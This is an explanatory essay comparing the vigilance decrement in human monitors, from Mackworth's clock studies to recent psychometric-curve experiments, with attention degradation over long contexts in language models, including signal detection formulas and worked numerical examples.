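# Vigilance Decrement in Human Monitoring and Attention Degradation over Long Model Contexts

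## What fails on a long watch and what fails in a long context

In psychology, vigilance is the ability to keep monitoring for a rare signal that comes at unpredictable times. Sentries, air traffic controllers and airport baggage screeners all need it. The longer people keep watch without a break, the fewer of the signals they report. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have studied it since the Second World War.

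Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have a weakness that sounds similar. They use a piece of information less reliably when a lot of other text surrounds it, and some make less use of the middle of a long text than of its beginning and end. Engineers often describe this in terms from human psychology. *Context rot* (Lee, 2025) quotes a 2025 blog post in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote that language models have an "attention budget" and compared it to the limited working memory of humans. The comparison may hold, but working memory is what a person uses to keep a phone number in mind, and a sentry who has watched an empty fence for an hour has almost nothing to keep in mind and may still miss an intruder. Whether the human and machine declines are related depends on what declines in each.

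### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay watching for the small blips of light that indicated German submarines. They were thoroughly trained and had an obvious reason to try hard, because any submarine they missed was free to attack Allied shipping. Yet they missed more and more blips as the watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Research Council.

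The Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, date the commission to 1943. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, writes that the aim was to find the best length for an operator's shift.

Mackworth studied the operators' working conditions and then built a laboratory task that reproduced the monotony without the aircraft. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review written for a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describes the apparatus. The observer watched a clock face with no numbers or marks. Once every second, a black pointer moved 0.3 inch along the circumference. Occasionally it moved 0.6 inch instead. This double jump was the signal, and the observer pressed a key on seeing it. The task lasted two hours. The blank face presumably mattered because, without marks,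 an observer who looked away during a double jump could not work out afterwards that it had happened.

Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives the rate of double jumps as about 12 per half-hour, while Shalev gives it as 12 in 20 minutes. Both could be right if all 12 signals in each half-hour fell within 20 minutes. At the half-hour rate, the pointer made 1,800 moves for every 12 signals, and a full watch had 48 signals among 7,200 moves.

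In vigilance research, the event rate is the number of events per minute, counting both signals and non-signals, and here it was 60. The signal probability is the share of events that are signals, here one in 150, or about 0.7 percent, so nearly all events required no response.

In See's summary, correct detections fell sharply from the first half-hour to the second. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts this early loss at about 10 percent after 30 minutes of watch; other accounts of the same work give 10 to 15 percent. Over the third and fourth half-hours, detections fell slightly further in See's summary and stayed low in Shalev's account.

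This effect is modest in absolute terms. With 12 signals per half-hour, a loss of 10 to 15 percent means one or two more misses in the second half-hour than in the first. It mattered because the signal was easy to detect. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, points out that the original question concerned signals that observers rarely miss when tested beforehand. The people watching the clock could see a double jump, but they stopped reporting some of them after doing nothing more strenuous than looking at a dial. A half-hour's rest restored their performance.

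Teichner's report also gives a reason to read the clock figures with care. An average over half an hour cannot show when within that half-hour the loss occurred, and Teichner complained that investigators who summed their data over 10 to 30 minutes were hiding the part of the curve that changes fastest. A later analysis by Teichner, which See cites, found that the decline was complete 20 to 35 minutes into a session and that at least half of it occurred in the first 15 minutes. Much of the decline therefore happens during the first half-hour, when people are popularly thought to perform well.

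The other reason is that eye fatigue may account for some of the decrement Mackworth recorded. Teichner compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that the loss was small when the signal was static, such as a spot of light, and larger when the observer had to follow something that moved, as with a jumping clock hand. Teichner assumed, without measuring it, that eye fatigue caused the extra loss. The decrement does not depend on the clock, though, because experimenters have since found it with many other displays and with sounds.

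### Hits, false alarms and what lies behind them

Mackworth's main result, a count of detections, is ambiguous. An observer who presses the key less often may have become worse at telling a double jump from a single one, less willing to report doubtful cases, or both. Researchers have used signal detection theory to distinguish these two changes since the early 1960s (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). The theory starts from the four possible outcomes of any event.

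| | Observer reports a signal | Observer reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The event was a signal** | Hit | Miss |
| **The event was not a signal** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Suppose that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence that it was a signal. Signals give more evidence on average than non-signals, but both vary, so some non-signals look more like a signal than some signals do. The observer has to set a threshold, called the criterion, and report only the events whose evidence exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence for signals and the average for non-signals, measured in standard deviations of the evidence. Moving the criterion changes how often the observer reports a signal but does not change sensitivity.

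Researchers can compute both from two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of signals that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of non-signals that the observer reports by mistake. Writing z for the function that turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where c is one common measure of the criterion. It is zero when the observer is as likely to miss a signal as to raise a false alarm, and it grows as the observer becomes more cautious. (Much of the vigilance literature uses a related measure, β, which also rises with caution.)

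An invented example shows why false alarms matter. An observer begins a watch with a hit rate of 84 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, which gives a d′ of 3.05 and a c of 0.53. Later the hit rate falls to 69 percent. If the false-alarm rate has also fallen, to 0.5 percent, then d′ is 3.07 and c is 1.04, so the observer detects signals as well as before but is much more reluctant to report them. If the false-alarm rate has instead risen to 5 percent, then d′ is 2.14 and c is 0.57, so the observer has become worse at telling signals from non-signals, with little change in willingness to report. The two cases need different remedies, even though the hit rate fell by the same amount. An observer who has become too cautious may need only new instructions about when to report, but these would do little for one who has become worse at recognizing signals.

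A third possibility is a lapse, which fits neither measure. The observer may look away, doze or think about something else, and so not process the event. Klein and Feltmate note that lapses reduce both hits and false alarms, and that in the data they are hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Vigilance researchers have argued for sixty years about how much sensitivity, criterion and lapses each contribute to the decrement.

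### How a language model uses its context

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one. Its context is all the text it can use to produce the next token: the instructions, any documents the user has supplied, the conversation so far and what the model has already written. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the context can contain. By Lee's account, context windows grew from 4,096 tokens in 2022 to a million in early 2024. A million tokens is enough for several long novels.

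The model produces one token at a time, and before each one it compares the latest position in the text with every earlier token. The computation that does this goes by the name of attention. The name comes from psychology, but the thing is arithmetic and involves no mental state. It has three steps. First, each token j so far receives a score, s_j, which is higher the better that token matches what the current position calls for. Next, the model turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

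w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i)

Finally, it multiplies the list of numbers that carries each token's information, v_j, by that token's weight, w_j, and adds up the results to get the weighted sum Σ w_j v_j.

The division in the second step makes the weights always add up to one, so attention is a fixed budget shared among the tokens. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth token that also scores 2 is added, the weights become 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.40. The first token's weight drops from 0.67 to 0.40, even though its own score is the same, because another token now matches equally well.

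Not every added token does damage. A token that scores very low takes almost no weight from the others, and a trained model can give the right token a score so high that thousands of irrelevant ones hardly matter. A model also repeats this calculation many times for each new token, in parallel and in successive layers, with different weights each time, so information that gets little weight in one place may get plenty in another. The fixed total of attention weight makes a decline possible, but only testing can show whether one happens and how large it is.

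The first of the tests' two findings is a position effect, meaning that performance depends on where information sits in the context. Lee reports that Greg Kamradt hid a single sentence in long documents in late 2023 and asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 about it, and that both models had the most trouble when the sentence was in the middle. Nelson Liu and colleagues had already found that models used information at the start and end of the context better than information in between, and had named this pattern "lost in the middle."

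The second is a length effect, also called context rot, in which performance falls because the context is longer, regardless of where the information is. Researchers at Adobe reported in February 2025 that GPT-4o answered 99 percent of their questions correctly in short prompts and 70 percent in prompts of 32,000 tokens, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 88 percent to 30 percent. Their questions required inferences that relied on knowing, for example, which city an opera house is in. Developers had by then made a great deal of progress on simpler tests like Kamradt's, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task as well as the model.

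A test like Kamradt's does not cover every outcome in the table above, because every document contains the hidden sentence. The question also tells the model what to look for. A correct answer is roughly a hit and a wrong one roughly a miss, but without documents that lack the sentence, the test cannot count false alarms. Its score therefore cannot separate sensitivity from criterion, and neither could Mackworth's count of detections. A fairer comparison with a human watch would need documents in which the right response is that there is nothing to report.

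### Three variables that loose comparisons run together

Shalev opens by illustrating why long tasks are hard with the example that a spelling mistake is easy to spot in one sentence and harder to spot in a long text. But someone reviewing a long text has been working for longer, has more text in front of them, and may be looking for a mistake on page 150 instead of in line one. Because these three things change together, the example cannot show which of them makes the mistake harder to spot.

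Time on task is how long, or for how many events, the observer has been working without a break. A ticket inspector at a station gate looks at one ticket at a time. After three hours, the inspector's time on task has grown, but the tickets are still the same length and have the date printed in the same corner.

Context length is the amount of material. Imagine two people who have just started work, each with one minute to find the notice period in a contract. One contract has two pages and the other has two hundred, and in both the clause is halfway through. Neither person has had time to tire, but the one with the longer contract is much more likely to fail.

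Position in context is where the relevant information sits in the material. Suppose a shopping list has twenty items, one of which is a child's medicine. The odds of the shopper forgetting the medicine may well depend on whether it is first, tenth or last, even if the list is equally long and the shopper equally fresh.

Length and position are a little harder to separate than these examples suggest. Position can mean distance from the start of a text or distance from its end, and when the text grows, at least one of these distances changes. If an experimenter keeps a sentence at the beginning and adds 30,000 tokens after it, its distance from the start stays the same, but its distance from the end grows by 30,000 tokens. Studies of long contexts need to state which distance they held fixed, and readers comparing them need to check.

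Mackworth's classic experiment on human vigilance varied time on task, while Kamradt's on long model contexts varied the length of the document and the position of the target information. Mackworth's observers had no growing body of material to search, because each pointer movement was brief and did not have to be remembered. A signal's place in the sequence simply reflected how long the observer had been watching. Kamradt asked one question about each document, so the test involved no sustained monitoring. Human detection drops early and stays low through the end of the watch, whereas a model that misses information in the middle of its context does better again towards the end.

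These variables can increase together in practice, which is probably why people so readily compare the two failures. Suppose a model checks files for security flaws one after another and keeps everything it has read and written in a single context. By the five-hundredth file, it has made 499 judgements, its context is very long, and the instruction that told it what to look for is far back. If it starts to miss flaws, the length of the context or the distance to the instruction could be the cause, even if the misses look like fatigue. If the model instead received each file in a fresh context, with the instruction repeated, the number of judgements would still rise, but length and position would stay the same. This isn't possible with a human inspector, because the effects of the morning's work carry over to each new item.

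The remedy for a missed warning depends on its cause. If time on task wears an operator down, a rest might help in the second hour, but moving the warning to the top of the page will not help much. If a model misses the warning because of the text's length and the warning's position in it, a rest would not help, but where the warning appears could matter a great deal. Do the two declines have a common cause, and does the answer change where a warning should go?

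## What declines in a human observer during a watch

Observers may report fewer signals as a watch goes on because their sensitivity falls, their criterion for reporting a signal becomes stricter, or their attention lapses more often. Reports can also drop because observers change how they guess during lapses. An observer who realizes that an event has just passed unseen can press the key as a guess or do nothing, and people who have learned that signals are rare tend to do nothing.

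### Four ways to lose hits

Solving the earlier formulas for d′ and c gives the hit rate H and false-alarm rate F that an observer should produce:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ, the inverse of z, turns a number of standard deviations into a proportion. The formulas put zero halfway between the average evidence for signals, d′/2, and the average for non-signals, −d′/2. The observer reports every event whose evidence exceeds c.

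An observer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0.5 has a hit rate of Φ(0.5), or 69 percent, and a false-alarm rate of Φ(−1.5), or 6.7 percent. If c rises to 1.0 while sensitivity, d′, stays the same, the hit rate falls to 50 percent and the false-alarm rate to 2.3 percent.

Lapses require an addition to the model. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, assume that an observer is either attentive, and compares the evidence with a criterion, or inattentive, and guesses. Write ℓ for the lapse rate, the share of events on which the observer is inattentive, and g for the guess rate, the share of lapses on which the observer reports a signal anyway. Then

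H = (1 − ℓ) Φ(d′/2 − c) + ℓg

F = (1 − ℓ) Φ(−d′/2 − c) + ℓg

The table shows three ways the same observer could drop to 50 percent hits. The last two columns give the d′ and c that a researcher would calculate from the two rates using the standard formulas, which ignore lapses.

| What changed | Hits | False alarms | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (start of watch) | 69% | 6.7% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
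| Criterion rises to 1.0 | 50% | 2.3% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Sensitivity falls to 1.0 | 50% | 15.9% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Lapses on 28% of events, with no guesses | 50% | 4.8% | 1.66 | 0.83 |

In the bottom row, the observer's sensitivity and criterion were the same as at the start for the events they processed, but the researcher would conclude that sensitivity had fallen and the criterion had risen.

A change in guessing can also make sensitivity appear to rise. Suppose the observer lapses on 28 percent of events throughout the watch, and reports a signal on half of them at the start but none by the end. The hit rate falls from 64 to 50 percent and the false alarm rate from 19 to 5 percent. The calculated d′ rises from 1.24 to 1.66, although the observer's eyesight and judgement are no better.

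Gyles and colleagues point out that a hit rate and a false-alarm rate are only two numbers, so they cannot determine four unknowns. Many experimenters do not use both rates, and Hemmerich and colleagues find that the field still relies too much on hit rates, accuracy and reaction times.

### Criterion or sensitivity?

For most of its history the debate concerned only the first two components. Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist, opened it at a symposium on vigilance in 1961. Researchers at the time treated false alarms as blind guesses and used them to estimate how many hits were lucky. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory had asked observers how confident they were in each answer, and the ratings fitted a criterion that shifted during the watch, not blind guessing. They published the work in 1963 and concluded that observers become more cautious with time while d′ stays the same. Klein and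 Feltmate note that hits did not fall in that experiment, so there was no decrement for the stricter criterion to explain.

Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. Their observers watched a steadily moving clock hand for brief pauses. False alarms were common enough to measure, and d′ fell as the watch went on. It fell even in a forced-choice version of the task, where observers had to choose among alternatives and so could not be more or less willing to report. This was good evidence that a stricter criterion did not fully explain the decline in performance.

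Broadbent and Gregory tested sensitivity again in 1965, using a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds. The signal was a slightly brighter flash. After each flash, observers said yes or no and whether they were sure. d′ again did not fall. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity might drop only in tasks that demand difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate consider this highly unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor found a decline at every level of difficulty they tried, with d′ ranging from 3.0 to 1.0. Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

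The speed of the task was a better predictor of whether sensitivity (d′) would decline. In 1965, Jane Mackworth found that d′ for brighter flashes fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1968, she compared a steadily moving clock with the jumping clock from Norman Mackworth's original experiment, and d′ fell only with the steadily moving one. The decline in the original experiment, which started the field, may therefore have involved no loss of sensitivity.

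In 1977, John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 further studies. A stricter criterion almost always explained part of the decrement, and often all of it. Where the drop in d′ was statistically significant, it was about 20 percent.

Raja Parasuraman tried to identify when sensitivity falls during a watch. His taxonomy, first published with Roy Davies in 1977, sorted vigilance tasks by event rate, whether people watched or listened, how many sources they monitored and the kind of comparison required. In a simultaneous comparison, the event itself contains everything the observer needs, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In a successive comparison, the observer has to compare the event with a remembered standard, as when both lights are dimmer than usual. Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when a task combined successive comparison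 with a high event rate (at least 24 events per minute), and that it did not always fall even then.

He tested this in 1979 with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute over three 15-minute periods. In the simultaneous task, each event was a burst of noise and the signal was a tone inside it. In the successive task, each event was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one. Hits and false alarms both declined in all four combinations of task and speed, as expected if observers adopted a stricter criterion, but d′ declined only in the fast successive task. In a second experiment, with pairs of lights, d′ likewise fell when both lights dimmed together but not when the observer could compare one with the other.

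The taxonomy is appealing because it makes a definite prediction and gives a plausible reason for it, namely that a remembered standard can fade or blur. It did not survive the next large review intact. In 1995, See and three colleagues pooled 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, which contained 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they took the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last and divided it by a measure of the variability in the data. The average was 0.71, conventionally a fairly large effect, and the great majority of conditions showed a decline. (The 0.71 is in units of that variability, so it does not mean that d′ fell by 0.71.)

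Some of the declines did not fit Parasuraman's account. The seven conditions with slow, simultaneous tasks and sensory signals had an average effect of 0.91, although the account predicted no loss of sensitivity there. The 45 conditions with fast, successive tasks and sensory signals, where a loss was supposed to be most likely, averaged 0.72. Seven conditions are not many, and See and colleagues did find that the predicted effect for successive sensory tasks rose with event rate, from close to zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. Still, they concluded that loss of sensitivity was much more widespread than researchers had believed.

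### The floor under false alarms

Swets had found mostly stricter criteria, while See and colleagues found lost sensitivity nearly everywhere. In 2016, David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek proposed that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity was an artifact of modern tasks. Many of these tasks are short or easy, and people make hardly any false alarms in them. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, but false alarms that are already near zero can barely fall. Hits then decline while false alarms stay about the same, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, accept this argument and conclude that a stricter criterion and a loss of sensitivity become indistinguishable when false alarms start at or near zero.

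An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. An observer has a d′ of 4 throughout the watch, and c rises from 1.0 to 1.5. Hits fall from 84 to 69 percent, and the expected false-alarm rate falls from 0.13 to 0.02 percent. If the first and last periods of the watch each contain 75 non-signals, the observer will most likely make no false alarms in either. Researchers cannot calculate d′ from a false-alarm rate of zero, because z of zero is minus infinity, so they substitute a small number. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) substitutes 1 percent. With that substitution, the calculated d′ falls from 3.33 to 2.83 and c rises from 0.66 to 0.91. The calculation shows only half of the real change in criterion, along with a loss of sensitivity that did not happen.

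If most of the studies share the error, averaging their d′ values does not remove it, and the large average effect in the meta-analysis could be partly an artifact.

Thomson and colleagues also ran an experiment designed to raise the false-alarm rate enough that it could fall during the watch. People watched a stream of words and reported any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For a second group, some of them were lures, which named animals without four legs and appeared as often as the signals. When the researchers calculated d′ from all the words, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity. When they compared signals with lures alone, where false alarms were frequent enough for a drop to be measurable, the criterion still became stricter but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

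Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues replied with several objections in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (2017). One is that a floor on false alarms distorts measures of the criterion as well as measures of sensitivity, so it is not a reason to dismiss one and keep the other. The example above supports this, since the calculated c was also wrong. But the objection does not restore the evidence for a loss of sensitivity, because data from tasks with almost no false alarms cannot settle the question for either side.

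They also object that lures create a third category of event, which gives three possible sensitivities and two possible criteria where the theory assumes one of each. This seems less serious, because the observers had one key and needed only one threshold for pressing it. Gyles and colleagues make a more worrying point about symbolic tasks in general. When the categories are clear-cut, errors are more likely to be guesses or slips than the result of noisy evidence. Someone who responds to "duck", for example, probably knows how many legs a duck has. If so, false alarms to lures do not measure sensitivity in the way the theory requires.

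The remaining complaint was that Thomson's participants did the 12-minute task online, wherever they liked and possibly with other people around. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, a 2018 follow-up by members of the same group, counted only two earlier studies that had run basic vigilance tasks online. Later online experiments have produced clear changes over time on task, so the method evidently works, though people may lapse more at home than in a laboratory. Fraulini and colleagues maintain that sensitivity falls during a watch, but they do not deny that observers also become more cautious.

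The choice of measure can also make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't. Many researchers prefer A′ to d′ because it supposedly makes no assumptions about how the evidence varies. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which true sensitivity stayed constant, yet A′ declined whenever the criterion moved away from neutral in either direction. They therefore qualify their own finding of a significant fall in A′, from 0.905 to 0.886.

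Some measured losses of sensitivity are harder to explain away. Robison and colleagues gave 595 students a nine-minute task in which letters and zeros flashed for 40 milliseconds against a patterned background, and the students had to report the zeros. Among those who received no feedback, sensitivity (d′) fell by about 0.17 from each block of 90 characters to the next, or about 0.7 over the five blocks. False alarms did not fall, and in a second, 18-minute experiment with 99 participants, they rose slightly. A floor effect can hide a fall in false alarms, but it cannot explain this rise. Lower sensitivity would produce it, but so would more frequent lapses if people pressed the key during some of them. Hit and false-alarm rates alone are not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

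### How a psychometric curve separates the four

An ordinary vigilance experiment has one kind of signal and one kind of non-signal, so it yields only two numbers, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Experimenters can learn more by varying the strength of the stimulus from event to event and plotting the share of events that people report against that strength, which gives a psychometric curve. In one such task, two small marks appear on a screen and the observer reports when the gap between them exceeds a certain size. People almost never report very small gaps and almost always report very large ones, so the curve is S-shaped.

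It has the formula

P(x) = ℓg + (1 − ℓ) Φ((x − m)/s)

where x is the strength of the stimulus, m is the strength at the middle of the S, and s describes how gradually the curve rises. Each of the four components affects the curve differently:

- A stricter criterion increases m and moves the whole curve to the right, because the observer now needs a larger gap before reporting.
- Lower sensitivity increases s and makes the curve less steep, because the observer confuses gaps that used to look different.
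- More lapses bring the top and bottom of the curve closer together.
- Fewer positive guesses during lapses lower both ends by the same amount.

The curve's asymptotes are the levels it approaches as the stimulus becomes extremely weak or extremely strong. They reveal lapses because an observer who did not process a stimulus is no more likely to report it when it is obvious. Suppose someone lapses on 10 percent of events and reports a signal on 30 percent of those lapses. That person will report 3 percent of events when the stimulus is extremely weak and 93 percent when it is extremely strong, which is the 90 percent they processed plus the same 3 percent. A researcher can calculate both rates from the asymptotes. They are 90 points apart, so the lapse rate is 10 percent, and dividing 3 by 10 gives a guess rate of 30 percent.

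This works only if the experiment includes stimuli strong and weak enough to show where the curve levels off. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, a study of decision-making, counts only asymptotic errors as lapses, because people can also get the easiest item in an experiment wrong when it is not very easy. A criterion that moves during data collection can also produce misleading results. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* explains that pooling such data averages curves in different positions, and the average can appear to have lapses even if the observer never had one. The criterion moves in this way when an observer grows more cautious during a watch. Comparing short periods reduces this problem, and most of the studies below compare the first four minutes with the last four.

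### What the curves have found

Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani introduced the method to vigilance research because recent work had suggested that losses of sensitivity were spurious, as they explain in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*. In their 2021 experiment with 99 young adults, the criterion became stricter, lapses became more frequent and sensitivity fell. For a while this was the best evidence that the loss of sensitivity was real, because neither a floor on false alarms nor lapses could easily explain it.

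Rafael Román-Caballero, Elisa Martín-Arévalo and Juan Lupiáñez then applied the method to existing data from 553 people who had watched for small vertical displacements of an arrow, and published the reanalysis in 2023. The original analysis, which used A′, had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate report that the reanalysis with psychometric curves found evidence for lapses instead. The criterion also became stricter. Both analyses used the same responses, so the difference came entirely from the method. This makes the reanalysis the most direct demonstration that lapses can be mistaken for lost sensitivity.

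Román-Caballero and colleagues suggested an explanation for the conflict with the 2021 result. McCarley and Yamani's task required people to remember a standard, and their memory of it might have become less accurate even though their perception had not. This explanation is close to Parasuraman's idea about successive comparisons.

Later experiments have mostly counted against a loss of sensitivity. In *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023) tested groups of 102 and 192 people online. They found decisive evidence for a stricter criterion, more lapses and fewer positive guesses, but no strong evidence either way about sensitivity. In *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) registered their plan in advance and found that the criterion and lapses accounted for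 most of the decrement. In *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task*, observers judged whether a mark came from a narrow or a wide spread of positions, which requires a threshold on each side of the center. Hits fell clearly, and in the fitted model the fall was again due to a stricter criterion, lapses and changed guessing.

*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a 2026 study of 356 people, is the most demanding test so far and was designed to make sensitivity fail. Participants judged the gap between two marks against a remembered standard. The marks appeared in shifting visual noise, and a new pair came 40 times a minute. Parasuraman's taxonomy predicts a loss of sensitivity under these conditions. The criterion became stricter, lapses increased and positive guesses decreased, but the evidence was decisive against a loss of sensitivity. The study also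 reanalyzed data from an earlier report of lost sensitivity and traced that finding to a model of the wrong form. Such a model can create an apparent loss. For example, if a model doesn't allow for guesses, fitting occasional reports of very weak stimuli may require a less steep curve, which looks like lower sensitivity.

Another approach is to require an answer to every stimulus, so that silence can't be mistaken for a "no." Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, showed people a stream of images and asked them to classify each as short (1.64 seconds) or long (2.04 seconds). One image in ten was long. Over time, people answered "long" less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The criterion rose by about 0.07 in each period of roughly five minutes, while d′ did not change significantly.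 Failures to answer also became more frequent, but they did not drive the change in criterion. The design detects only lapses in which people give no answer, since someone who was daydreaming could still have pressed "short."

In 2025, Klein and Feltmate thought it unwarranted to reject losses of sensitivity altogether, and recommended repeating the old taxonomic work with methods that avoid the artifacts. The 2026 study did some of this, and its result makes their caution harder to justify for short watches. The 1963 forced-choice result is still some evidence of lost sensitivity, because neither a floor on false alarms nor a change of criterion can explain it. But lapses can explain it, since an observer who missed the stimulus must guess among the alternatives, and guessing lowers the score just as lost sensitivity would.

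The newer experiments are also short. Gyles's vigils lasted 12 minutes, compared with Mackworth's two hours. Teichner estimates that at least half of the usual decline occurs in the first 15 minutes, so these experiments probably capture much of it, but they cannot rule out a loss of sensitivity that begins an hour in. It is well established that observers adopt a stricter criterion and lapse more often during a watch, while a loss of sensitivity is possible but unproven. Gyles and colleagues judge that the change in criterion accounts for most of the fall in hits across the earlier curve studies.

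Even the criterion does not always change during a watch. Gyles and colleagues asked people to imagine guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, one for each server. The numbers averaged 490 when activity was normal and 510 during an attack, with a standard deviation of 20 in both cases. Averaging the four numbers halves the standard deviation to 10, so a perfect observer would have a d′ of 2. Attacks made up 20 percent of events, and the watch lasted 12 minutes.

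Among the 180 people analyzed, the lapse rate rose from about 5 to 7 percent between the first four minutes and the last four, and the share of lapses on which they reported an attack fell from 70 to 56 percent. The typical error in their estimates of the average shrank from 8.7 to 8.0, which by the usual formula raises d′ from about 1.51 to 1.56. The criterion stayed just below 500 throughout. These changes nearly canceled out. The changes in lapses and guessing alone would have lowered the hit rate by 1.4 percentage points, and the better estimates alone would have raised it by 1.0. The observed hit rate fell by about one point, too little to count as a clear decrement.

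The criterion may have stayed steady because participants were told that normal activity was usually below 500 and malicious activity above it. A person can remember the number 500 exactly, but not a brightness or the width of a gap. Signals were also much more common than in most vigilance tasks. In an earlier study that Gyles and colleagues cite, people compared pairs of digits, at most 2 percent of events were signals, and the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six.

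## Why human observers decline

As a watch goes on, observers lapse more often and need more evidence before they report a signal. Psychologists have proposed five main explanations. Observers may use up some mental resource, stop thinking about a task that is too easy, lose control over where their attention goes, find that the effort is no longer worth it, or learn that signals are rare and stop expecting them. All five predict that observers will detect fewer signals over time, so showing this decline again does not help to choose among them. Experiments need to vary something else, such as the length of a break or the reward for doing well.

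### What restored performance on Mackworth's clock

Norman Mackworth ran several versions of the clock test. Some observers watched for two hours without stopping, and others watched for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between. Another group watched for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone, and got only one message, after an hour, encouraging them to try harder. Klein and Feltmate report that the break, the call, and feedback on performance could each reduce or eliminate the decrement. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

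The call is hard to interpret because it combined an interruption with encouragement. Encouragement had no effect by itself, so the improvement probably came from the interruption, although a personal call may be more persuasive than an instruction. Either way, the call was much too short to count as a rest, so it should not have helped if observers had run out of something that takes half an hour to replace.

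Rest can reduce the decline. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock-like display and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. They detected fewer signals on the display and responded to the light more slowly as time passed, but both changes were much smaller in a group that stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes. In another experiment, an interruption after 40 minutes made responses faster again, and longer interruptions helped more.

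What people do during a break also matters. In one experiment, some participants rested, some switched to one of several other tasks, and others kept watching. Those who rested did best afterwards and those who kept watching did worst, while results for the other tasks varied. If monotony were the only cause of the decline, any change of activity should have helped about as much as rest.

Feedback tells observers what they missed, gives them a score to improve and makes the watch less dull. Mackworth's result doesn't show which of these effects helped.

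### Too much to do or too little

According to depletion theory, for many years the dominant explanation, attention draws on a limited supply that people cannot replace while they keep working. People rate vigilance tasks as hard work and often find them stressful, which fits the theory even though a task like watching a clock seems easy. If the theory is right, performance should decline more steeply on more demanding tasks, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite several experiments in which it did. Lack of sleep, which should leave people with less to draw on, also makes the decline worse.

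Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed almost the opposite, a view known as mindlessness theory. In their account, nearly every event on a watch calls for the same response, which soon becomes automatic. To respond correctly to a signal, the observer has to override this routine, which gets harder as it becomes more ingrained. The theory predicts that extra variety or difficulty should help. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018) cites supporting evidence that the decline is larger in more monotonous tasks, in more absent-minded people and in people with traumatic brain injuries. The brain-injury evidence does little to distinguish the two theories, because an injury could also reduce the supply of attention.

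Depletion theory predicts that adding a second task will make the decline steeper, while mindlessness theory predicts that it will make the decline gentler. Experiments have found both results, so they haven't settled which theory is right. One proposed explanation is that people do best with an intermediate amount to do. Fernando Luna and colleagues seemed to confirm this when they found that hits fell among people given one task or three, but not among people given two.

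Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo (2024), in *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, tried to repeat that result and registered their predictions in advance. Everyone saw the same displays, and only the instructions differed. Most events were rows of five arrows. In a fifth of events the middle arrow was out of line, which was the signal, and in another fifth a red countdown replaced the arrows. People with one task reported only the displaced arrows, those with two also stopped the countdown, and those with three did both and indicated which way the middle arrow pointed when it was in line.

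Hits fell at about the same rate in the one-task and two-task groups, and more steeply in the three-task group. This comparison covers only the half of participants who did not receive a weak electric current to the brain, which reduced the decline only in the three-task group. The result counts against the idea of a happy medium and appears to favor depletion, but three differences between the groups weaken that support. The three-task data came from two earlier studies, so participants were not randomly assigned to three tasks or fewer. The three-task group also began with 82 percent hits, compared with 94 and 96 percent in the others. Finally, only people with three tasks had a habitual response to ordinary arrows that they needed to override when a signal came, and mindlessness theory predicts trouble in that situation.

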